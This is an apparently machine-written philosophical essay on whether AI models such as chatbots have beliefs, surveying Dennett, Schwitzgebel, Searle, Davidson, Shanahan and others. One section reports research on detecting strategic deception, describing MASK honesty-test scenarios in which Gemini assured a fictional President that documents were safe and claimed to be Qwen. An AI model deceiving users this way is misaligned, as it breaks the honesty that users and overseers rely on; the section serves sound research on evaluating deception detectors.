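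Dennett accepts that two interpretations could be equally good but thinks this matters little for people. He borrows an analogy from John McCarthy, who compared interpretation to breaking a code. A short coded message might have several unrelated solutions, but a long one almost never does. Where two interpretations are equally good, and better than all others, Dennett says there is no further fact about which is right, though he regards the tie itself as an objective fact.

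Lewis tried to rule out some rival interpretations by preferring beliefs about fairly natural properties. Suppose someone suggests that the assistant believes the museum is closed on Mondays until the year 3000 and on Tuesdays after that. Nobody will ask the assistant for a plan that would distinguish this belief from M. Lewis's rule implies that the assistant believes M, which is the answer we want, but critics may reasonably ask whether the rule describes the assistant or only our preference for simple descriptions.

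How much indeterminacy matters depends on how the rival lists differ. It would not matter if one log contained M and another the equivalent proposition that the museum is open on no Monday, but it would matter a great deal if one log recorded that the assistant wanted to inform users and another that it wanted to please them. The abstract does not show that rivals that differ this seriously survive all the evidence. Its argument also targets interpretivism, while Chalmers allows a machine's internal workings to help settle what it believes. But internal evidence may not settle everything, as the example of the toad that snaps at beads suggests.

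McCarthy's analogy is less reassuring for chatbots than for people. A chatbot produces an enormous amount of text, but a long message helps a codebreaker only if it uses one code throughout. If a chatbot behaves like a different character in each conversation, its output is more like many short messages in different codes.

### Taking ordinary attributions literally

People already say that chatbots answer questions, make suggestions and misunderstand instructions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that we should take such remarks literally. As Millière and Buckner explain, Cappelen and Dever start from our everyday practice of recognising mental acts. We can usually tell when a person has answered a question without having a theory of answering or examining the person's brain. Cappelen and Dever think we should rely on the same practice with language models.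 It leads us to say that the models answer questions too, which they take as a strong initial reason to believe that the models do.

They then argue that answering a question makes sense only as part of a larger set of mental states. To answer, the assistant must intend to respond and have beliefs about what the user asked and what the answer is. So whatever justifies saying that it answered also justifies attributing these beliefs and intentions to it.

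Dennett defines belief by predictive success. Cappelen and Dever instead argue something closer to the ordinary thought that if a thing plainly does what believers do, the burden of proof is on those who deny that it believes. This seems fair against a critic who dismisses all talk of machine belief without saying what machines lack.

The difficulty is that "answer" has two senses. We say that a search engine or a recorded telephone menu answered our question, but few of us conclude that it has beliefs. A sceptic can accept that the assistant answers in this thin sense and deny that it answers in the sense that requires beliefs and intentions. The argument works only if our everyday practice picks out the richer sense, but that practice developed among people, where the two senses nearly always go together. Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" lets a sceptic describe all the same behaviour without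 settling whether the assistant has beliefs.

The argument also doesn't establish what the assistant believes. If the assistant answers "It's closed on Mondays" and then plans a Monday visit, the answer may justify attributing to it the belief that the place is closed on Mondays, but the plan counts against doing so. We still have to find the interpretation that best fits everything the assistant does.

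### Belief attribution in research on deception

Researchers who want to detect deception by AI systems cannot easily avoid these questions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. A bluffing poker player fits this definition because he acts on what the other players will believe, whereas an opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. To test a detector of strategic deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, so they need to know what the system believes and wants.

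Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explicitly adopt Dennett's criterion. In their version, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps us predict what the system does. An internal representation may be enough for belief, but they do not require one. They point out that we can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. They accept that the method has limits. If someone says "I left my keycard at home", there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

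Three main difficulties have been reported in applying the intentional stance to language models. First, we can assume that an animal wants food and safety, but it is unclear what, if anything, a language model wants, so we have to guess both its beliefs and its desires from its behavior. Second, in ordinary conversation a language model acts only by saying things. We can often catch a person in a lie because their actions contradict their words, but if a chatbot contradicts itself, we may have no other action to show which statement it believed. Third, a language model's beliefs seem to change easily with the context.

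One of their examples comes from MASK, a set of honesty tests that other researchers designed. The prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House. After a security breach, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the model also wrote stage directions describing the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues showed it similar MASK prompts and asked what job their author probably had, it often answered "AI safety researcher".

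In another test, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini then identified itself as Qwen and usually kept doing so under questioning. After MASK prompts, by contrast, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini once told to stop role-playing. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect either. Smith and colleagues suggest that the plain instruction had changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie.

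This shows that Dennett's criterion can distinguish pretending from believing, since the two lead to different predictions about what happens when someone says "stop". The evidence is not conclusive, because the model might simply have followed one instruction more faithfully than the other. Smith and colleagues think the results with "pretend" count against this explanation, but almost all the evidence still consists of the model's verbal output.

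The same problem arises if the assistant normally says that the museum is closed on Mondays, but tells a user that it is open every day after reading this in a company's instructions. The assistant may be lying for the company, or it may now believe the instructions. If it can also book tickets and has to avoid wasting the user's money, we can test this by seeing whether it books a Monday visit. For roughly this reason, Smith and colleagues suggest studying systems that take actions, but they warn that behaviour in realistic settings can be even harder to interpret because it has more possible causes.

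### What a successful attribution allows us to infer

Suppose that attributing M to the assistant works well across many plans, answers and bookings. On Dennett's view, we may then go on to:

- predict what it will do in new cases where M matters, such as when a user proposes a Monday visit, though only in outline and with some failures;
- explain why it left the museum out of a plan by citing M together with its goals, provided that the behaviour does not really come from someone else, such as a hidden typist;
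- attribute further beliefs that it would need in order to act as it does, and those obvious consequences of M that bear on the task, until its behaviour shows otherwise.

The attribution does not entitle us to conclude that:

- the assistant believes every consequence of M, or even C, if it has not connected M with the date;
- it contains an internal sentence that means M, since Sally could have all of Mary's beliefs while working quite differently;
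- it is conscious, since Dennett says that some computers are intentional systems whether or not any computer can be conscious.

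## The view that propositions only measure a system's dispositions

If we can correctly say that an assistant believes M (the museum is closed on Mondays) when it has no internal sentence that means M, we must be using the proposition for something other than describing a part of the machine. One suggestion is that we use propositions as we use numbers in measurement. When we say that a rod is 2 metres long, we use the number 2 to pick out the rod's length, without implying that the rod contains the number. On the measurement view, when we say that the assistant believes M, we likewise use a proposition to pick out a state of the assistant.

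According to Matthews's survey, *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011), several philosophers, including Davidson, Stalnaker and Dennett, began to draw this analogy in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Davidson thought that to keep track of people's beliefs we need a collection of things with enough structure to match the differences among those beliefs, and that our own sentences would do. Matthews's book *The Measure of Mind* (2007) developed the analogy as an alternative to representationalism.

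### How numbers measure rods

You can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to make a longer rod. Neither operation involves numbers, but both follow rules. If rod a is at least as long as rod b, and b is at least as long as rod c, then a is at least as long as c. Joining a to b gives the same length as joining b to a. Joining the same rod to both a and b never changes which of them is longer. Enough copies of even a very short rod, joined together, will be longer than any other rod.

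From rules like these, mathematicians can prove a representation theorem, which says that we can assign a positive number L to every rod so that:

- a is at least as long as b if and only if L(a) ≥ L(b);
- L(a joined to b) = L(a) + L(b).

They can also prove that any two such assignments differ only by a constant factor, so choosing between metres and centimetres is just choosing a unit.

The theorem lets us do arithmetic instead of moving rods around. If one rod measures 2 metres and another 3, we know together they will span a 5-metre gap. The philosopher Chris Swoyer called this surrogative reasoning, because we reason about one thing by working with another that stands in for it.

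Some facts about the numbers correspond to nothing in the rods. A rod that measures 2 metres also measures 200 centimetres, and 2 is prime but 200 is not. A feature that changes when we switch to an equally good scale belongs to the scale, not to the thing measured. For example, 20 is twice 10, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

### Logical consequence as part of the scale

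C (the museum is closed on 5 October 2026) follows from M and D (5 October 2026 is a Monday). This is a relation between propositions, just as 2 + 3 = 5 is a relation between numbers. The entailment does not settle whether any relation between the assistant's states corresponds to it.

Even in physics, we have to check which operations on numbers correspond to operations on the things measured. If you mix a litre of water with a litre of pure alcohol, you get only about 1.93 litres, because the molecules pack together more closely. Both original measurements were still correct, but mixing these liquids corresponds to adding their masses and not their volumes. Similarly, if we say that the assistant believes M and D, and it recommends the museum for 5 October, we may still be right that it believes both. It may have both beliefs without drawing every conclusion that follows from the two propositions.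 On this view, closure under logical consequence may be surplus structure, a feature of the scale that we have mistaken for a feature of believers.

But some logical relations between propositions must correspond to something in the assistant. Otherwise we could learn no more about it from propositions than we learn about football players from their shirt numbers. We expect a system that believes M to behave differently from one that believes the opposite, and usually to leave the museum out when it knows that the day is a Monday. On the measurement view, we have to find out for each kind of system which logical relations are reflected in its states.

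Philosophers disagree about how much logical structure to expect inside the mind. Horowitz, in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation* (2025), thinks that successful attributions reveal a logical and syntactic structure there, although he denies that the mind has internal states with propositional content. Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, accepts that there might be some internal syntax but doubts that it would match the syntax of the beliefs we ordinarily attribute. He thinks that establishing such a match would take an extraordinary amount of evidence.

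### What corresponds to comparing and joining

For the analogy to be more than a loose comparison, there must be ways to compare and join belief states, as there are for rods. One could compare them by saying that state s includes state t if any system in s has all the dispositions that go with t. One could join them by putting a system into both states at once, for instance by telling the assistant M and D in the same conversation. Joining a rod to an exact copy doubles the length, whereas telling the assistant M twice should leave it with the same belief. Propositions represent this kind of joining better than numbers do, because "M and M" is equivalent to M.

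An exact theorem for belief would then say that we can assign a proposition P to every state so that:

- s includes t if and only if P(s) entails P(t);
- P(s joined to t) is the conjunction of P(s) and P(t).

Unfortunately, this would bring closure back. If we measure one state with M and another with D, then by the second condition we measure the joined state with "M and D". Since "M and D" entails C, the first condition implies that the joined state includes the state we measure with C. An assistant that believed both M and D would therefore have every disposition that goes with believing C, including the disposition to leave the museum out on 5 October.

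Replacing "entails" with "obviously entails" would weaken the first condition, but obvious entailment still could not match inclusion exactly. Inclusion is transitive (if s includes t and t includes u, then s includes u), and Jago's puzzle about trivial steps showed that obvious entailment is not. It seems that propositions can measure a real system's dispositions only approximately, and that we need some other way to find out how good the approximation is.

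Matthews offers only what he calls an informal sketch of a representation theorem. Decision theory has rigorous ones. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among actions satisfy certain rules, the person acts as if maximising expected value with definite credences. But the theorem assigns those credences to propositions whose logical relations it assumes. It also implies that anyone who satisfies the rules and is certain of M and D is certain of C, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that misses C.

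It is also hard to say when two attributions differ only in their units. Davidson compared rival interpretations of the same person to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. The formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but nobody has a similar formula for beliefs. In *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement*, Green draws the more radical conclusion that, on this analogy, even the division of a mind into beliefs and desires might be an artefact of the scale. Suppose the assistant never sends anyone to the museum on a Monday. We could say that it believes the museum is closed and wants users to have a good day, or that it believes the museum is open and wants them to miss it. Its other behaviour would normally rule out the second description, but we have no proof that it always will.

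### Explaining behaviour or only labelling it

Suppose we say that the assistant left the museum out of a Monday plan because it believes M. If believing M just is being disposed to do things like leave the museum out of Monday plans, then this explains little, much like saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Measurements can still feature in good explanations. A rod's being 3 metres long can explain why it won't fit in a lift. The length keeps the rod out, and the number only identifies that length. In his book chapter *Elaboration and Explication of the Proposed Measurement-Theoretic Account*, Matthews holds that belief reports represent internal states that have effects. On his version, "because it believes M" cites a cause, and the proposition identifies which one. The report doesn't describe how that cause works, just as a length in metres doesn't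 specify what the rod is made of.

A dispositionalist who does not want to mention internal states can answer with an example from Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile is informative, because it implies that the glass would have broken in many other falls too and that breaking it did not take a hammer. Saying that the assistant believes M similarly rules out coincidence and leads us to expect that the assistant will warn a user who proposes a Monday visit.

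Posłajko thinks most people mean something stronger. We normally use "because" to cite a cause, and he sees no reason to think we use it differently when we talk about beliefs. Brice Bantegnie had pointed out in reply to him that 7 is prime because only 1 and 7 divide it, which is not a causal explanation. Posłajko answers that we can know such facts by reasoning alone, whereas the link between a belief and an action is contingent. That seems a fair reply to the example about 7, but it does not work against the example of the fragile glass, since a fragile glass may or may not break in a particular fall.

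### Reports with no proposition to name

Everything so far assumes that a belief report refers to a proposition that measures the system's dispositions. In *Is Belief a Propositional Attitude?*, Buchanan (2012) rejects what he calls the face-value account, on which "S believes that p" is true if and only if S believes the proposition to which the that-clause refers. He argues that some belief reports are true even though there is no proposition that the that-clause, or the person using it, could plausibly be referring to.

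Reports about the assistant's beliefs might work like this. Suppose it has advised a user against a day out on Monday, and the user tells a friend, "It believes that everything is closed." "Everything" might mean every museum in the city, every place on the user's list, or every attraction within walking distance. Each reading gives a different proposition, and some could be true while others are false. The user may not have had a particular one in mind, but the report seems true if the assistant would advise against every outing the two friends might be considering.

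If Buchanan is right, a report can be true even when its that-clause doesn't express a proposition, contrary to claim (a). A defender of the face-value account could reply that the context selects one proposition without the speaker realising it, but it is hard to see what in this conversation would do so. Buchanan thinks such cases cast doubt on the idea that belief is a relation to propositions, and suggests that people can sometimes stand in the belief relation to something else. These cases are less of a problem for someone who regards propositions as a scale. We can truly say that a rod is about 2 metres long without having an exact number in mind, and a report could similarly place the assistant's state within a range of propositions.

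The measurement view also makes it less important what propositions are. Buchanan and Grzankowski (2019), in *Propositions as Objects of the Attitudes*, argue that the main role of propositions in a theory of mind is to keep track of how mental states represent things. We could track the belief that snow is red with the ordered pair of snow and redness, using the rule that the believer represents the first member as having the second. The reverse order would work equally well if the rule were also reversed. Neither pair represents anything by itself, just as the number 2 has no length.

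This freedom creates a problem when people think about propositions themselves. Mary may believe that the proposition that there is no largest prime number is plausible, but if many objects could equally well be that proposition, it is unclear which one she is thinking about. Buchanan and Grzankowski answer that we should define propositions as we define directions. Two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel, and two mental states have the same propositional content if and only if they represent the same things in exactly the same way.

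Their account starts from states that already represent something, so we can't use it to determine whether the assistant has any. Someone who wants to explain belief using only dispositions needs to say which dispositions a report of belief in M picks out.

### Belief as fit to a profile

Schwitzgebel, who gives the most detailed answer, compares beliefs with personality traits. Being an extravert means being disposed to act and react as extraverts typically do. Something in the brain produces those dispositions, but any creature with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted. On his view, believing M likewise means having enough of the dispositions we associate with believing M.

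He includes dispositions to act, to feel and to draw conclusions. Someone who believes M tends to say that the museum is closed on Mondays if asked, and to avoid going there on Mondays. They would feel surprised to find it open on a Monday. If they learn that a certain day is a Monday, they tend to conclude that the museum will be closed that day. The list could go on forever, and each item holds only if other things are equal. In unusual circumstances, the belief can even lead someone to do the opposite, so a burglar who believes M might visit the museum only on Mondays.

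Schwitzgebel calls his view superficialism because facts about low-level internal organisation matter only through the dispositions they support. He defends it with the example of two friends, Trina and Jordan, who have the same dispositions towards ugly trousers but quite different internal structures. Suppose we said that Trina "believes" the trousers are hideous and Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a third word for what they share, and we would use that word most, because we care what people think mainly because we care how they would act, feel and reason.

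This argument is persuasive about what we want the word "belief" for, but we still need to look inside machines. Nobody can observe all of a chatbot's dispositions, and Clever Hans showed how misleading a small sample can be. A superficialist can treat a discovery about the network as evidence of how the chatbot would behave in untested cases, without treating it as part of what belief is.

When someone has only some of the dispositions, Schwitzgebel often treats them as an in-between case. Suppose your local museum changed its closing day from Tuesday to Monday last month. You give the new day when asked, but you keep setting off for the museum on Mondays. It would be odd to insist that you definitely believe or definitely do not believe that it closes on Mondays. On Schwitzgebel's view, once we have described what you are disposed to do, feel and infer, there is no further fact about whether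 you believe it. The same could be true of an AI assistant.

| Situation | Full match with M | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks about closing days | It answers "Mondays", however they word the question | It answers "Mondays" | It names a different day each time |
| It plans a Monday outing | It leaves the museum out | It includes the museum in about half its plans | It includes the museum as often as on other days |
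| A user insists, without evidence, that Monday is fine | It keeps to its answer | It sometimes gives way | It agrees, as it would about any day |
| What "It believes M" conveys | We can expect all this, and similar behaviour in cases we have not tried | We can rely on its answers but not on its plans, so we should describe each separately | Nothing we can rely on, because the report is false |

In the middle case, the report is like giving a single temperature for a room that is hot at one end and cold at the other. It may be good enough for someone who only wants to know the opening hours, but it would mislead someone about to let the assistant book tickets.

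### Belief without consciousness

The table lists only behaviour, but Schwitzgebel thinks conscious experience matters too. A friend who says she likes your trousers while inwardly loathing them does not straightforwardly believe they are nice. He concludes that something with no conscious experiences could be an in-between believer at best. Most scientists doubt that present AI systems are conscious. Schwitzgebel expects this consensus to break down and researchers to disagree for a long time afterwards.

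Accounts based only on behaviour avoid this problem. If they are correct, Schwitzgebel argues, machines have beliefs as soon as they have the right behavioural dispositions, which may happen soon or may have happened already. Which machines could qualify depends on which behaviour counts. If a believer must be disposed to move around in the world we share, a robot could have beliefs but a system that only produces text never could. If dispositions to use language are enough, a language model could have beliefs too.

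Schwitzgebel suggests a new term, "belief*", for what a machine has if its behaviour fits the profile, whether or not it is conscious. He proposes that a language model might believe* M if:

- it would consistently output M, or something similar, when someone asked it directly;
- it would often output M when M was relevant to something else it was writing;
- it would rarely deny M, claim not to know, or deny something that followed straightforwardly from M and its other beliefs*;
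- when M and its other beliefs* straightforwardly implied something that mattered to its output, it would commonly output that too, or enter a state that made doing so easier;
- these dispositions would be fairly stable unless it received new evidence.

The fourth condition adds a limited form of closure to the profile. Like Cherniak's requirement, it allows an assistant to miss C, but an assistant that missed most such conclusions would not believe* M.

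When Schwitzgebel tried these conditions on models from early 2025, they usually failed. ChatGPT 4.5 changed its answer about whether waffles were better than eggs. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and gave the correct answer, cobalt. Developers have since replaced both models, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. Schwitzgebel already thought that models were stable enough about well-known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, to have a few beliefs*.

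He finds robots a clearer case. Suppose that a robot nursing assistant knows which drawer holds a patient's pills, and somebody secretly moves them. The robot goes to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved the pills. We would naturally explain this by saying that it thought the pills were still there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will find the asterisk too much trouble and will just say that robots believe things, until this becomes the literal meaning of the word. He does not claim that such robots believe things in the present sense. His prediction seems plausible, but a change in how we use "believe" could not settle whether robots believe in that sense.

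### Whether such beliefs are real

Posłajko agrees with much of this, but in his 2024 book *Unreal Beliefs* he argues that beliefs, though they exist, are not real in a strong sense. Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, traces this view to David Lewis's distinction between natural and non-natural properties. Any collection of things exists, however arbitrary, but only some collections form natural kinds.

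Posłajko asks whether the members of a category share surprising features beyond whatever defines it. Predators seem to share many features besides hunting other animals, while valves have little in common besides controlling a flow. He thinks people who share a belief are more like valves, and compares them to heads of state. Heads of state plainly exist, and diplomats have good reasons to keep the category, but we can't infer much about someone from their belonging to it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may plunge in joyously to show off British toughness. Posłajko argues that the belief alone predicts little, because so much depends on what else people think and want.

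He also thinks our ordinary idea of belief is partly mistaken, because we attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour but then assume that each is a stored internal state that causes what people do. Schwitzgebel replies that ordinary thought about belief partly fits a dispositional view and partly fits an internal-state view, and that dispositionalism is a fair way to make it precise. He regards everyday categories as real enough even if they do not match scientific ones. Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, argues that Posłajko's grounds for saying that beliefs exist are also grounds for calling them real by his own definition.

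This dispute matters little for machines. Even if human beliefs are only as real as heads of state, the assistant's beliefs could be as real as ours. The dispute also doesn't change what we should expect of an assistant that fully matches the profile for M.

The two philosophers' disagreement about robots matters more. Schwitzgebel urged Posłajko, who thinks that belief has no hidden essence, to be generous in attributing beliefs to machines. But Posłajko wants to be able to say that a system only seems to believe things, and he notes that even Dennett called chatbots "counterfeit people" in 2023. Since Posłajko cannot appeal to what is inside the system, he requires a richer set of dispositions for belief. He imagines a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner that answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers and uses its information to achieve goals set by someone else.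 He doubts that it really believes anything, because it has no plans or motives of its own.

Wright's example gives some support to this higher standard. If what a belief leads someone to do depends on what they want, it is unclear what dispositions M would involve in a system that wants nothing. But this is only a reason to require that the system have some goals, not that it set them itself. A travel agent who doesn't care about museums and plans only what customers ask for can still believe that the museum is closed on Mondays.

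Posłajko calls his proposal preliminary and adds that if belief has no hidden essence, we can also ask whether extending the word to robots would serve our social and moral aims. That is a good question about how we should use the word, but someone deciding whether to trust the assistant's plan for Monday still needs to know what the assistant is disposed to do.

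## The view that machines have no beliefs, or only something like beliefs

Posłajko denied beliefs to his imagined cross between a chatbot and a vacuum cleaner because it has no motives of its own. Other philosophers have more general reasons for thinking a machine could behave exactly as if it believed M (the museum is closed on Mondays) and still not believe it. John Searle's reason is about content. He thinks nothing in the machine means that the museum is closed, except in the way a sign on the museum's door does. Donald Davidson and Murray Shanahan are more concerned with the attitude. They doubt that the machine takes M to be true, even if something in it has the right meaning.

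### Searle and borrowed content

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a supply of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by shape in the rule book and passes out other characters, which the people outside read as sensible answers. The person is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

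Critics replied that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. Defenders of the reply say that this begs the question, because the memorised program could produce a separate understanding of Chinese without the English speaker knowing about it.

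Searle later put his point in terms of original and derived content. The words on the museum's door, which mean that it is closed on Mondays, have derived content because their meaning comes from how people use them. A visitor's belief that the museum is closed has original content because it does not depend on anybody else's interpretation. On Searle's view, the assistant is like the door, in that whatever content we find in it comes from its makers and users.

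Dennett denied that anything has original content in Searle's sense. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he describes a drinks machine that goes into a certain state when it detects an American quarter. If someone moves it to Panama, a local coin of the same size and weight will put it into the same state. At first we might call this a mistake. But once the owner uses the machine to collect Panamanian coins, the state means that a Panamanian coin has arrived, and an American quarter would cause a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

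Searle could accept all this, since it makes the machine's content depend on its users. Dennett then argues that we are in the same position. Suppose you want to be alive in the twenty-fifth century, so you have your body frozen inside a robot that must find power and avoid danger for hundreds of years. The robot would need to make its own plans, and might pursue goals you never thought of. Searle would have to say that its states have only derived content, because you had it built for your purposes. But natural selection built us as what the biologist Richard Dawkins called survival machines for our genes, so if the robot's content is derived because of where its purposes came from, ours is too.

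Searle's defenders can answer that natural selection, unlike the robot's owner, never meant anything, so we cannot have borrowed our content from it. That is a real difference, but it is hard to see why a state should have less content of its own because somebody planned the process that produced it. The comparison with the door also fits the assistant's printed words better than its internal states. A sign-writer chooses the words on a sign, but no developer decided that particular weights should mean that the museum is closed on Mondays, and people do not normally read those weights. If the weights mean anything, it is because of how training produced them and how the system uses them.

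### Davidson and the concept of belief

Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that nothing can have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief.

1. A creature that has beliefs can be surprised. Suppose I believe that there is a coin in my pocket, and I empty the pocket and find no coin.
2. To be surprised, I must notice a difference between what I believed and how things are.
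3. So I must have the idea that I believed something and that it was false.
4. To have that idea, I need the concept of an objective truth that does not depend on what I think.
5. A creature gets this concept by communicating with others, since two speakers who respond to the same object can discover that they disagree about it.

On Davidson's argument, a state that changes whenever a museum changes its hours is a belief only if its owner also understands that it could be mistaken. He accepted that dogs and infants therefore have no beliefs.

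Many philosophers think this consequence shows that the argument goes wrong, probably at the third step. A dog that digs for a bone, finds nothing and tries another spot seems to have discovered that the bone is not where it thought, and it can do this without thinking about its own thoughts. Similarly, an assistant might load the museum's website, find that the museum now opens on Mondays, and revise its plan. To do that, it needs a state about the museum that evidence can change, but it does not obviously need a state about that state.

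Unlike a dog, though, the assistant can write "I was wrong about that", which might suggest that it meets even Davidson's requirement. Suzgun, Gur, Bianchi and colleagues tested how well 24 language models handle sentences about belief and knowledge (*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They used 13,000 questions, divided among 13 tasks and built from true and false statements. In one task, the user tells the model "I believe that p" and then asks whether the user believes that p. The right answer is yes, whether or not p is true.

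When p was true, GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time, but when p was false, it did so only 64.4% of the time. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models did much better when the false belief was somebody else's:

| Models | False belief of the user | False belief of a third person |
|---|---|---|
| Newer | 62.6% | 95% |
| Older | 52.5% | 79% |

Suzgun and colleagues also found that most of the models did not robustly grasp that a person can know something only if it is true.

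The third-person results suggest that the newer models could usually distinguish "she believes it" from "it is true". The failures may have occurred because developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, which led the models to respond to the false claim instead of the question about the user. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

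Answering questions about belief is a different ability from believing. A very short program could find the words "I believe that" in a prompt, compare what follows with the question, and print "yes". It would score perfectly on a test of whether it can identify the user's beliefs, without believing anything. Conversely, most three-year-olds fail standard tests of whether they understand that someone else has a false belief, but few people doubt that a three-year-old can believe that the biscuits are in the tin. Poor results on questions about belief therefore count against a model's having beliefs only if Davidson is right that believers need the concept of belief. Even then, Davidson's requirement is that believers grasp that they themselves might be wrong, so it would be more relevant to test whether a model revises its earlier statements in response to good evidence but not mere insistence.

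### Shanahan and the missing world

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks a chatbot called BOT the same question. Both answer that it is Burundi. Bob understands that Alice wants to know and that his answer will affect what she believes. He could also check it by looking at a map, asking an expert or going there. The language model inside BOT only computes which words are likely to come next. It does the same with "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", for which the likely words are "the Shire". The difference between a fact about Africa and a fact about a novel matters to the reader, but Shanahan thinks it does not affect what the model does.

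Knowing which words usually come next is also different from knowing a fact. A model may predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but, as Shanahan points out, it makes no sense to say that anyone knows that twinkle twinkle little.

Shanahan denies that a language model has the attitude of belief, because it cannot compare its sentences with the world or with what other speakers say. He explicitly takes no position on whether the words it produces have meaning. He distinguishes his question, what it takes for a sentence to express an attitude, from Davidson's question of whether there can be belief without language. He also leaves open that a larger system built around a language model could have beliefs. When he asks whether a system "really" believes something, he means only whether we would still want to use the word "believes" once we knew how the system worked.

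Shanahan is too quick to say that the model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. If tracking the facts helps a network predict text, some of its states may be sensitive to truth, and it might process geography and fantasy novels differently. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does. The more general assumption that a thinker needs senses is also controversial. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, traces it to Aristotle and Aquinas and argues that it is false.

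Shanahan considered several ways to connect a language model to the world. A system might consult Wikipedia regularly and update its network to match. He thought this made talk of belief more compelling for the system as a whole, but not for the network inside it. He was warier about models that describe images, since a model that says "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the background. He also discussed SayCan, a robot in which a language model suggests actions, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module uses sensors to estimate whether the robot can carry them out. Its use of language was still very limited compared with ours.

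Assistants can now search the web, run the programs they write and revise the ones that fail. If the travel assistant opens the museum's website, finds that its earlier answer was wrong and changes its plan, it has compared its words with something outside itself. The website is only more text, but so is Alice's evidence when she looks up Burundi on Wikipedia.

Shanahan's argument therefore no longer applies to every assistant. It still applies to a model that answers from its weights alone, and to an assistant that could look up the hours but never does. It also partly applies when a correction lasts only as long as the conversation. If the assistant saves the new hours in a memory file and its weights stay the same, deleting the file may bring back the old answer. In that case, we should attribute the corrected belief to the model and file together, which is close to what Shanahan recommends.

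Better tools would not satisfy him completely. He thinks talk of belief applies most naturally among people who share a world, a way of life and an evolutionary history. This is a good reason not to infer too much from a belief report. We expect a friend who believes the museum is closed to feel bad about sending us there, but we have no similar grounds to expect this of the assistant. His view is a weaker reason to deny that the assistant believes M if the assistant checks M, corrects it and acts on it.

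Fluent conversation cannot replace such checks. Cappelen and Dever observe that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with older chatbots but persists with language models. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply that a model might stay consistent without our attributions being correct, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

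### Chatbots as characters

Shanahan later offered a more positive account. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which he wrote with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, much as an actor does. The network has learned from text by and about enormous numbers of people and could continue a conversation as many different characters. The developers' training and instructions make it likely to continue as a helpful assistant.

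They illustrate this with a guessing game. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object at the start. But if the user gives up, asks for the answer and then has the chatbot generate it again, the second answer may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. In that case, the chatbot was playing the part of someone with a particular object in mind, and never had one in mind itself.

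On this account, we can say that the assistant character believes that the museum is closed on Tuesdays, as we say that Hamlet believes that his uncle is a murderer. This lets us make useful distinctions between false answers without claiming that the machine really believes anything. If the answer comes from outdated training data, the character will probably repeat it each time we regenerate the response. If the network made it up, the day will vary. If the prompt has cast the character as a dishonest tour guide, the answer will change when we change the role.

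The comparison with actors is limited because the actor who plays Hamlet has beliefs of his own, such as that the play ends at ten. If no such actor is behind the assistant character, it is less clear what it means to call the character's beliefs a performance. Hamlet's beliefs also lack their usual effects on stage, where his sword kills no one, whereas money leaves the user's account when the assistant character books a ticket. The more stable the character is, and the more its supposed beliefs guide real actions, the less difference there seems to be between playing someone who believes something and believing it.

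### Frankish and the chat game

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) deliberately adopts a theory of belief that favours language models: Dennett's view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires we need to attribute to it to predict what it does. In his test, ChatGPT 3.5 answered that the novelist Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Its further answers were that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that an admirer who wanted to see where he married should go there. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. (In another trial, it answered Paris.) By the same reasoning, he credits it with millions of other beliefs about the world.

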